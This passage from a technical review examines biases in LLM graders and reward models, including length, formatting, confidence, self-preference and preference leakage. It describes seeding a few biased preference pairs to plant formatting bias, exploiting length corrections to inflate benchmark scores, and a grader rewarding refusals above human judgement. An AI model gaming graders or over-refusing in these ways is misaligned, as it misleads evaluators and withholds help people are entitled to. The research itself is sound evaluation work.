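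The biggest weakness of language-model proposals is that the proposer may share the grader's biases. A model that favors a certain style may not identify it as a fault, and in Wang and colleagues' search, Claude can also eliminate a candidate bias because it has the same bias. An autoencoder finds differences without help from a language model, which only names them afterwards. A bad name can still mislead the analyst, but the feature stays on the list. An analyst who can run both methods could therefore add the autoencoder's features to the search's first 64 candidates and test them all with the same rewrites.

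## Measuring preferences for length and formatting

Researchers have measured preferences for length and formatting more often than any other surface preference, and developers have worked hard to remove them. Most of the graders tested in 2023 and 2024 favoured longer answers with more bold text and lists. Recent reward models vary more, and some now penalise length so heavily that they prefer shorter wrong answers to longer correct ones.

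### Three measures of a preference for length

The simplest measure of a grader's preference for length is the correlation between an answer's word count and its score. It requires no new verdicts, but it doesn't separate a preference for length from a preference for content.

A padding test lengthens an answer without adding information, for example with the repeated lists in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4 rarely preferred the padded version, but they tested only 23 answers, so the true rate at which it does could be from about 1% to 28%. A grader can also pass this test by detecting the repetition and still favour wordy prose.

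The third measure compares a short and a long version of the same content. It comes closest to what people usually mean by length bias, but lengthening an answer nearly always adds content.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) show how far these measures can disagree. They tested an older reward model, DeBERTa, and four recent ones on school maths problems. For each problem, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote a wrong answer (184 words on average) and a correct one (171 words), then expanded the correct one to an average of 477 words. They counted how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one. They also measured the correlation between score and length on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

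| Reward model | Correlation of score with length | Short correct answer wins | Long correct answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.47 | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.30 | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.37 | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa could not tell right answers from wrong ones when they were about equally long, so its 83.7% comes from length. The four recent models have the opposite fault. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the wrong answer in 19% of pairs when the correct one was short, and in 44% when it was long. The models' developers selected training data to avoid a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. That is plausible, but they don't compare the models with versions trained on unselected data.

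Reward scores correlate positively with answer length for all five models, but the correlations alone don't show that the models favour long answers. The longer answers in the benchmark may often be better, and the correlation pools answers to different questions, whose reward scores aren't comparable. When the researchers compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation was only 0.10 on AlpacaEval's general instructions and 0.08 on the maths problems.

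The maths test keeps the final answer the same but changes other content, because the instruction for the long version asks for more explanation and context. A grader could reasonably take marks off for 477 words about a school sum, but not so many that a wrong answer scores higher. The small model that expanded the answers may also have introduced mistakes. Having the same model shorten the long versions again, as in double rewriting, would show how much of the penalty comes from the rewriting.

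These results are for reward models. BiasScope's length check and gpt-5.1's preference for longer academic advice suggest that prompted graders can favour length too. This preference differs between model families, so developers have to measure it for the grader they use.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Developers can easily exploit a grader's preference for length in AlpacaEval, the benchmark that compares every model with one fixed baseline. GPT-4 Turbo is both the grader and the baseline, and the designers had not corrected for length because people showed a similar preference. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that telling the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50.0% to 64.3%. Telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

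They fit a regression to the verdicts:

P(model wins) = sigmoid(m + φ·tanh(d/σ) + k·g).

Here m is the model's advantage over the baseline, d is the difference in length, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference. Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so extra length matters less as the gap grows. The coefficient φ measures how much length helps this model. The last term accounts for how difficult the instruction is for the baseline (g) and how strongly that difficulty affects this model's results (k).

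To adjust the win rate, Dubois and colleagues delete the length term, recompute the model's chance of winning on each instruction and average the results. This estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons. On half of the instructions its answers are as long as the baseline's, and it wins 52%. On the other half they are 300 words longer, and it wins 68%. The standard deviation of the length difference is 150 words, so the longer answers have d/σ = 2 and tanh(2) = 0.96. Leaving out the difficulty term, the regression fits these results with m = 0.08 and φ = 0.70:

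| Instructions | Calculation | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Equal length | sigmoid(0.08) | 52% |
| 300 words longer | sigmoid(0.08 + 0.70 × 0.96) | 68% |
| 300 words longer, length term deleted | sigmoid(0.08) | 52% |

The adjusted win rate is therefore 52%, and most of the model's lead disappears. This adjustment is too harsh if the model writes longer answers to the questions where it has more useful content to include. The difficulty term corrects for that only to the extent that the same questions are also hard or easy for the baseline.

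The adjustment narrowed the range of the baseline's win rates with the concise and detailed instructions from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. An early version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places on the leaderboard, while Snorkel-Mistral, an open model whose answers were more than twice as long, fell eight. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for this improvement is suggestive (p = 0.07).

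The adjustment doesn't remove all of the effect. Claude 2.1 still scored 18.2% when told to be concise and 30.3% when told to give detail. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's adjusted win rate moved between 23% and 29% as the researchers changed the requested length. Some of the remaining difference may be deserved, since a very short answer can leave out something useful.

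A developer can also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to length, and the adjustment raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%, with almost no effect on entries that weren't manipulated.

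### Style control on Chatbot Arena

People's votes depend on style too. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a correction for Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena. It adds four style features to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that each model has a score and each feature has a coefficient. The features are length and the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. For each feature, the regression uses the relative difference

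(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B),

which it then normalises. An answer of 520 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) therefore counts as only slightly longer than one of 500, with a relative difference of 0.02. An answer of 40 tokens counts as much longer than one of 20, with a difference of 0.33.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
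| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the features have a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of the time against an equally strong model. An answer with one standard deviation more lists wins about 51% of the time. Leaving length out of the regression makes the coefficient for lists more than three times as large, so most of the voters' apparent preference for lists came from the length of the answers that contained them.

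These effects are much smaller than the 19-point win-rate difference that Movva and colleagues found for Markdown on Arena votes. Their regression didn't account for which model wrote each answer, so if stronger models format more, some of the 19 points may come from model strength rather than Markdown. The two analyses also define formatting differently, which may explain part of the gap.

With style control, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warns that another factor, such as step-by-step reasoning, may make answers both longer and better. The estimated effect of length would then include some real differences in quality.

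The leaderboard, now called Arena, publishes its rankings for text, vision, search and documents both with and without style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard returned to ranking without style control by default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026, Arena added two more terms to correct votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats. One corrects for users' preference for the answer on the left, and the other corrects for an advantage that models have when they come from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a competing leaderboard that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting.

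Arena has also tried adding emojis and tone, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to label each model's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. These figures come from ordinary votes too, so the very positive answers may also have been better in other ways.

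### Experiments on bold text, lists and emojis

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) measured graders' preferences for formatting by comparing answers with and without it. They collected answers from seven open models, chose 200 that contained a given feature, and made a copy of each with the feature removed. The table shows how often graders preferred the version with the feature, counting a tie as half a win.

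| Grader | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 85.0% |
| Pairwise-Llama-3 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 47.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 30.5% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 21.0% |

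With 200 pairs, results between about 43% and 57% are compatible with no preference. Six of the seven graders clearly favoured bold text and five favoured lists, but only three favoured emojis and three disfavoured them. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that its developers retrained to remove other biases. Its preference for bold text was weaker than FsfairX's, but its preference for lists was stronger (84.0%, compared with 68.5%), so reducing some biases doesn't guarantee that others shrink.

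The edited answer was always the one without the feature. If the removal left a clumsy sentence or ran a list together into a block of text, the grader may have penalized that rather than the missing feature. Deleting a link also deletes information, so GPT-4 Turbo's 87.3% preference for answers with links may be partly justified.

Zhang and colleagues also report that GPT-4 favours formatting more strongly than people do. In human votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of winning answers and 4.5% of losing ones contained bold text. In GPT-4's verdicts on AlpacaEval, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. But every AlpacaEval pair includes an answer by GPT-4, so if GPT-4 uses a lot of bold text and usually wins, the gap will be wide even if formatting has no effect on the verdicts. The removal test is better evidence that GPT-4 Turbo favoured bold text, although it includes no comparison with people.

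The way the grader scores answers may also matter. In UltraFeedback, a dataset where GPT-4 rated helpfulness, honesty and other qualities separately, 3.2% of the preferred answers and 2.6% of the others contained bold text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that scoring specific qualities reduces the influence of formatting. But the answers also differ between the datasets, so grading one set of answers both ways would be a better test.

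All of these graders are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones can differ. Skywork-Critic chose the answer with emojis almost every time, while the later Skywork reward model in Wang and colleagues' formatting check scored answers with emojis much lower.

### How a little biased data changes a reward model

Zhang and colleagues also tested how a preference for formatting can get into a reward model. They took preference pairs from UltraFeedback, removed any that contained bold text or lists, and added a few pairs in which the formatted version always won.

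| Biased pairs added | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is about 500 pairs or fewer. That was enough to create a strong preference for bold text or lists.

The experiment makes this easier than it would be in practice. After the deletions, no remaining pair had a formatted answer that lost, so nothing in the data contradicted the biased pairs. The researchers also made both the training and test pairs by stripping formatting from answers, so the reward model may have learned to recognise stripped text. Adding the same 500 pairs to an ordinary dataset would show how large the risk is for developers who don't filter their data.

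The bias then spread to models trained with these rewards. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with four of the reward models. It already used many lists and a lot of bold text, and it used more of both after all four runs, including the one with the reward model that had seen no biased pairs. In another experiment, methods that keep generating and scoring new answers during training amplified the bias more than training once on a fixed set of answers.

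### Confidence, answer order and familiar styles

A confident tone strongly affects reward models' scores. Fein and colleagues compared answers of the form "The answer is X" with versions that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Hedging the correct answer lowered the five reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On multiple-choice maths problems, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher in 0.7% of cases.

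The edit uses a fixed phrase instead of a language model's rewrite, so it changes nothing else. It is reasonable to prefer a direct correct answer to a hedged one, but the preference hardly depended on whether the reward model could answer the question. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of the correct answer 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the options correctly, and 98.6% when it hadn't. Training on such scores could teach a model to sound sure when it is guessing.

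The order of options in the user's question can affect reward models' scores, even though these models can't favour whichever answer comes first. Fein and colleagues wrote questions ending in "The answer is either" followed by four options, and moved the correct option from first place to last. This changed Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy by 24.3 points on maths problems, but by only 1.8 on MMLU. The recent models generally did better when the correct option came first, while DeBERTa did better when it came last.

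The same study tested whether reward scores favor the style of particular language models. For each of ten models, the researchers measured the likelihood per byte that the model assigned to an answer and subtracted the median for the other nine. A high value means that the answer is unusually typical of that model. They correlated these values with the reward scores of 4,800 answers. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but for some models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, which corresponds to 4–16% of the variation in score rankings.

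Fein and colleagues interpret this as style contaminating the rewards. But text to which a capable model assigns high probability may also be better text, so the correlation can't separate the effect of style from that of quality. Rewriting answers in another model's style while keeping their content would give stronger evidence.

### Removing a bias from a reward model

Fein and colleagues propose a repair that doesn't need retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, h, just before it computes the score. The researchers average these numbers over long correct answers and over short ones, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that represents length. They then remove that direction from every answer:

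h_new = h − (p·h)p.

Suppose each answer is represented by two numbers, p = (0.6, 0.8), and a short answer has h = (2, 1). Then p·h = 2, and h_new = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). If a longer version differs only along p, with h = (2.6, 1.8), then p·h = 3 and h_new is again (0.8, −0.6), so the two versions now get the same score.

On the maths problems, this reduced AllenAI-Llama-8B's penalty for long correct answers from 25.0 points to 6.4, and DeBERTa's bonus from 34.2 to 0.8. Skywork-Llama-8B's penalty fell only from 7.5 points to 5.5. A similar repair nearly eliminated the average penalty for hedging. It worked less well for the order of options, where Skywork-Llama-8B's gap on maths fell from 24.3 points to 19.1. The researchers don't expect it to work for model-specific styles, which are too entangled with content to lie along one direction.

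Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length repair. Fein and colleagues accept any loss clearly smaller than 5 points, which is generous because the top five models on the benchmark are only about 5 points apart. When they used the repaired models to pick the best of 64 answers to maths problems, the share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Developers who train their own reward model can use a method from Zhang and colleagues that splits the reward into two scores. One score absorbs the effect of formatting, the other is trained not to correlate with formatting, and the developer uses only the second. An ordinary reward model preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. The split version lowered these rates to 50.5% and 53.0%, with about the same accuracy on most benchmark categories. Deleting every training pair that contained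 formatting, 57% of the data, also removed the preferences but lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points.

Both repairs need access to the reward model's weights or its training. For a commercial grader such as gpt-5.1, an outside analyst can adjust the verdicts afterwards, as in length-controlled AlpacaEval, or change the grading prompt.

### When a correction goes too far

Length and structure can help readers, so removing their effect entirely can make a grader worse. This may have happened to the recent reward models that rank long correct answers below wrong ones. Fein and colleagues therefore ask only that length not make a grader prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

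When a question has no correct answer, human choices are usually the standard for judging a grader's preferences. On Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewrite pairs, people chose structured answers about as often as the reward models did, but chose the longer version much less often. By that standard, a developer should reduce the models' preference for length and leave their preference for structure unchanged.

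Length-controlled AlpacaEval sets the length term to zero, which goes further than matching human preferences would require, because Arena voters also favour longer answers. The better agreement with their votes suggests that removing GPT-4 Turbo's whole length preference was better than leaving it in place, but it doesn't show that zero is the best value. Reducing the length term to the size found in human votes might improve agreement further, though Dubois and colleagues don't test this.

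A benchmark can also miss the harm a correction does. Before measuring accuracy, Zhang and colleagues removed the test pairs in which only one answer had bold text or a list. This stops formatting from inflating the results, but the test then can't detect whether the corrected reward model undervalues a list where one would help.

Stating the desired length in the request is one way to avoid the problem. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many requests don't specify the expected length, so nobody can say whether a long answer is too long. If the user asks for at most 200 words, a program can check the length and the grader can judge the content. If the request sets no limit, an analyst can use separate weights for each type of prompt.

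## Measuring whether a grader favours its own answers

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to favour answers by itself or related models more than their quality warrants. A language model comparing its own answers with another model's will often choose its own, but that choice may be correct, because a strong model writes the better answer most of the time. Measuring self-preference therefore requires an estimate of quality that doesn't come from the grader. *Play Favorites* (2025) points out that without one, a grader can look biased just because the other models' answers are worse.

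### From a raw rate to an excess

Researchers have used people, panels of other graders and known correct answers to estimate quality. If W is the share of pairs in which the grader picks its own answer, the simplest formula for each standard is:

- People: excess = W − share of pairs in which people pick that answer
- Panel: excess = W − share of pairs in which most of the panel picks it
- Correct answers: excess = W − share of pairs in which it is the correct one

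Suppose a grader compares its answers with a rival's on 1,000 questions, and exactly one of the two answers to each question is correct. It picks its own answer 650 times, a raw preference of 65%. If its own answer is correct on 600 questions, it picks its own answer only 5 percentage points more often than a grader that always chose correctly would.

Even those 5 points may not be self-preference. Say the grader picked its own answer in 540 of the 600 pairs where it was right, and in 110 of the 400 where it was wrong. A grader that couldn't solve a problem may also miss the mistake in anyone else's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore swap in a wrong answer by another model and have the grader compare it with the same correct answer:

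excess = P(picks its own wrong answer) − P(picks another model's wrong answer).

If the grader picks 100 of the 400 substitutes, the excess on these questions is 27.5% − 25% = 2.5 percentage points, or 10 verdicts out of the original 1,000. The same swap on the other 600 questions would show whether the grader also favours its own correct answers.

### Self-recognition

Zheng and colleagues had too little data in 2023 to say whether GPT-4 favoured its own answers. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles. Each model then chose the better of two summaries and, in a separate prompt, identified which one it had written.

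GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those written by people, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 73.5% accuracy. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, both of those models exceeded 90% accuracy. Across the fine-tuned versions, the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

Panickssery and colleagues say this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. One reason for doubt is that fine-tuning also made the models more confident, which pushes both scores away from 50% together. Versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels, fell on the same line, so the link doesn't seem to depend on training a model to recognise itself. The study also had no human judgements of which summaries were better.

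### Human choices and the familiarity account

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, added that comparison, using votes from Chatbot Arena and eight graders. Their formula is

bias = P(grader picks its own answer, if people do) − P(grader picks the other answer, if people do).

GPT-4 had the largest bias of the eight graders. It agreed with people on 94.5% of the pairs where they chose its own answer, but on only 42.5% of those where they chose the other one, so its bias, the difference between the two rates, was 0.52.

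Simple subtraction gives a much smaller figure on the same data. People chose GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, or 87.6%, and GPT-4 chose it in 89.9%, a difference of 2.3 percentage points. The 0.52 is hard to interpret when people prefer one model's answers this often. If GPT-4's answer had been better in every pair, every human vote for a rival would have been a mistake. A perfect grader would have disagreed with all of those votes and received the maximum bias score of 1. Not all of the votes were mistakes, but human votes are noisy enough that 0.52 probably overstates GPT-4's self-preference.

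Wataoka and colleagues also proposed that graders favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model gives each next word a high probability. If the typical probability is 1/2, the text's perplexity is 2, and if it is 1/4, the perplexity is 4. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model.

The researchers could calculate perplexity for six of the graders. Most preferred the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did. Four of the six were about equally likely to pick an answer of a given perplexity whether or not they had written it. This fits the familiarity account better than the recognition account. But the researchers couldn't test the familiarity account on GPT-4, which had the largest bias, because its perplexities weren't available.

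### A panel of other graders

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as its standard. On 500 AlpacaEval instructions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and preferred its own 52.3% of the time. Llama preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, and the panel preferred them 54.5% of the time. By the panel's standard, Qwen slightly undervalued its own answers, although comparing it with Llama alone would have suggested favouritism.

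A panel can have biases of its own, so the researchers compared it with human annotators on 100 pairs of Llama answers. The panel and the annotators agreed on 74% of the pairs. The larger model's win rate was 66% according to the panel and 63% according to the annotators.

Chen, Wang and colleagues report that larger graders show less self-preference. When they paired different sizes of Qwen2.5 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the excess was 41.7 points for the 0.5-billion version and 2.1 points for the 14-billion one. With 500 pairs, chance alone could produce an excess of 2.1 points.

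The first result could come from guessing. A grader that guesses at random picks its own answer half the time, however bad that answer is. If the panel preferred the tiny model's answers in about 8% of pairs, random guessing alone would produce an excess of 42 points. The control by Roytburg and colleagues supports this explanation. On AlpacaEval, the same 0.5-billion-parameter model gave its own worse answers a 49.8% chance of winning and other models' worse answers a 50.0% chance.

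### When self-preference is justified

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths, multiple-choice and coding questions with known answers. Eleven graders compared their answers with those of the same seven models. The researchers looked at pairs with exactly one correct answer and measured

justified share = pairs where the grader rightly picks its own answer / all pairs where it picks its own answer

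harmful rate = pairs where the grader wrongly picks its own answer / all pairs where its own answer is the wrong one.

On the maths problems, the justified share was 96.6% for Qwen2.5-72B and 95.2% for the strongest Llama model. On the other two sets, it was between 81% and 89%. So when strong models chose their own answers, they were usually right. But Qwen2.5-72B's harmful rate was 86% on maths and 73% on the multiple-choice questions, and more capable models tended to have higher harmful rates.

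Both results can hold because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one in a pair. Suppose its answer is right in 960 of 1,000 pairs and wrong in the other 40. If it picks its own answer in 940 of the 960 and 34 of the 40, its harmful rate is 85%, yet 940 of the 974 times it picks its own answer, or 96.5%, are justified. An average over all pairs would hide the high harmful rate, which is a serious problem if the grader's job is to catch its own mistakes.

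### How much survives a control for difficulty

A high harmful rate could still mean that the question was too hard for the grader. Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier set-ups, including those of both Chen groups, with substitute answers from other models. GPT-5 judged which news summaries were worse, and a panel of three models judged which answers to the other open-ended questions were worse. The table gives the average probability that a grader assigned to the worse answer in a pair.

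| Grader and questions | Its own worse answer | Another model's worse answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, multiple choice | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, the control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Many published rates therefore reflect poor grading as much as favouritism.

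But that average understates the excess that remains in the stronger graders. GPT-4 was more likely to choose another model's worse summary than its own, which counts as a 136% reduction and offsets cases where the excess stayed large. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B still had an excess of about 20 points, although these estimates come from only 58 and 20 questions respectively.

The substitutes might also have been worse than the grader's own answers. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis with substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the grader and got similar but less precise results. A shared wrong conclusion is therefore unlikely to explain the remaining excess.

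### Favour towards related models

Models from one developer share training data and methods, so a grader may also favour answers from other models by its developer. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. In each family, one model graded and a different model wrote the answers, so no grader judged its own text. Every grader compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders.

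The obvious test compares a grader's support for its own family with its support for the others. By that measure, Qwen's grader was 16.0 points biased towards Qwen and Yi's wasn't biased at all (−0.4). But Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. Awuni and colleagues instead keep the answers fixed and change the grader:

lift = support for a family's answers from its own grader − average support for them from the other graders.

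Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the time with Qwen's grader and 54.4% with the other graders, a lift of 7.6 points. Yi's answers had the same lift, winning 49.7% of the time with Yi's grader and 42.1% with the others. Gemma's lift was 8.4 points and Llama's was 3.4, and the average was 6.7.

The lift overstates a grader's favouritism, because the other graders also favour their own families when those compete with the tested grader's family. With four families, the lift is 4/3 of the actual favouritism, so an average lift of 6.7 points means that graders give their own families about 5 points more on average than a neutral grader would. The effect barely changed when the researchers added human verdicts on a subset of pairs to the analysis, so differences in quality that people noticed don't explain it.

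Familiarity explains much more of the effect. Graders gave the words in answers from related models a typical probability of about 1/2, compared with 1/4 for other answers. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their regression, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity causes that share of the effect. Related models also have similar preferences and habits, which could make text both more predictable and more appealing to the grader.

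### Models trained on the grader's answers

Developers often train a new model on answers written by an older one. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether a grader then favours its "students". They trained copies of Mistral-7B on answers to 30,000 prompts from GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash or Llama-3.3-70B, and had the three teachers grade the results. Their score takes two teachers and their students, and averages over both students

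(win rate from its own teacher − mean of the two teachers' win rates) / that mean.

If two students are equally good and each gets 60% from its own teacher and 40% from the other, the score is (60 − 50)/50 = 20%. The researchers tried several relations between the grader and the model that wrote the training answers, using GPT and Gemini models:

| Who wrote the training answers | Score |
|---|---|
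| The grader itself | 23.6% |
| A student of the grader | 19.3–22.3% |
| Another model in the grader's series | 8.9% |
| A model from another series of the same family | 2.8% |

The score also grew steadily with the share of training data that the teacher wrote, with no safe threshold. It was only 5.2% when the teacher supplied preferences between answers instead of writing them.

The effect doesn't appear for every pair of teachers. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 had a score of −0.1%, while each scored well above zero when paired with Gemini. Perhaps GPT-4o and Llama favour similar answers, and Gemini favours different ones. In that case, the score measures how much two graders' preferences differ, and a student learns its teacher's preferences.

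When asked to recognise their students' answers, the graders scored between 30% and 53%, roughly what guessing would give, so they didn't need to recognise their students to favour them. A small classifier trained to tell three students' answers apart was right 82.4% of the time, which shows that the students did pick up recognisable patterns. The weak correlations that Fein and colleagues found between reward scores and the styles of particular models could have a similar origin.

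### Splitting the preference into features

If a grader favours related models because of their habits, feature discovery should reveal some of those habits. Wedgwood and colleagues found that gpt-5.1 chose answers by OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. They also found that the autoencoder feature for fulfilling harmful or inappropriate requests instead of refusing them was active in about 25% of the cases where gpt-5.1 preferred the OpenAI answer and people didn't, which they think probably explains some of the gap.

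The explanation is plausible, because gpt-5.1 rates refusals more highly than people do. A grader that rewards refusals will favour any model that refuses often, whether or not the same company made both. But the paper doesn't report which answer refused, or how often the feature is active in undisputed pairs. If it is active in 25% of undisputed pairs too, its presence in the disputed pairs doesn't explain the disputes.

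This effect is probably too small to explain much. The win-rate difference for this feature was about six points lower for gpt-5.1 than for people. In a pair where one answer refuses and the other complies, gpt-5.1 is therefore only about 3 points more likely than people to pick the refusal. Even if the OpenAI answer had refused while the other complied in a quarter of all pairs, and the reverse had never happened, this would account for less than 1 of the 12 points. Six points is an average, so the effect could be stronger for some requests.

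Noise in people's choices may account for more of the gap. Suppose OpenAI's answers deserve to win 70% of the time, and verdicts flip at random 10% of the time for gpt-5.1 and 25% for people. Then gpt-5.1 will choose OpenAI's answers 66% of the time and people 60%, a gap of 6 points without any favouritism.

A better test would compare gpt-5.1 with claude-sonnet-4.5 and gemini-3-flash-preview on the same pairs, since the three graders agree with each other more than with people. An analyst could then fit the regression with a term for OpenAI authorship, add the describable features and see how much the authorship coefficient shrinks. Any remaining effect would come from something the features don't capture, such as familiar phrasing or better answers.

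### Testing the remedies

Hiding the author's name removes one influence on the grader. Panickssery and colleagues labelled two summaries with their authors, then swapped the labels. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary that carried their own name on one of two news datasets, but there was no clear change on the other. Ye and colleagues treat the effect of a well-known model's name as a bias separate from self-preference. Developers should hide names, but most of the self-preference in these studies appeared when the grader saw no names.

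Paraphrasing is also meant to hide the author's style, but results are mixed. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in an "attractive" style, which reduced the excess for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points. If the rewriting also made the two answers more equal in quality, the excess would have shrunk even for a grader that guessed. Li and colleagues found that removing style cut the score for one pair of teachers from 17.5% to 9.0%, but did not help for GPT-4o and Llama, whose score was already near zero.

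They also tested remedies on human-labelled pairs where one answer came from a student model of GPT-4. The measure equals Wataoka and colleagues' formula multiplied by 100.

| Remedy | Bias towards the student |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Changed grading prompt | 18.3 |
| Paraphrased answers | 18.7 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Correction fitted on separate examples | 7.3 |

Only the last remedy made much difference, and it requires examples on which someone has already measured the bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict substantially reduced the harmful rate. Roytburg and colleagues, who controlled for difficulty, found no consistent benefit, and self-preference rose in Qwen models. Reasoning may mainly help graders spot wrong answers, whoever wrote them.

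A mixed panel can offset self-preference whatever its cause. If each grader gives its own family 5 extra points, a panel with one grader from each of four families cancels the effect when models from two of those families compete. A model from a fifth family would still be at a disadvantage of about 1.25 points on average against a model from any of the four, because one grader favours its opponent. Awuni and colleagues found that changing which graders were on the panel altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a balanced panel, although some of these changes must come from ordinary disagreement between graders.

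*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model family for grading and excluding it from the models being tested. It adds that bias may persist because different models' training data overlap. Developers rarely disclose which models' answers they trained on, so the people running a leaderboard may not know which entries were trained on the grader's answers.

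## Deciding whether a found preference is an error

An analyst who has measured a grader's preferences and confirmed them by rewriting answers still has to decide what to do about them. Some of these preferences may be right, and removing those would make the grader worse. The analyst may also have missed some biases, and so needs to know which ones the search could have found.

### What the search may have missed

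One way to check a search is to plant a bias and see whether the search finds it. Wang and colleagues did this with three features that simple pattern matching can detect: an opening such as "Sure", section headings and lists. They made two graders from the same ordinary reward model. Whenever an answer had the feature, they raised the first grader's score by a fixed amount and lowered the second's by the same amount. They also added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects a score. They then checked whether the language model that starts their search would propose the planted feature after reading sample answers and scores.

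It proposed the feature most often when many of the samples had it and many didn't. But each detection rate comes from only ten runs. If it finds a feature in five of the ten runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 24% to 76%, and if it finds the feature in all ten, the true rate could still be as low as 72%.

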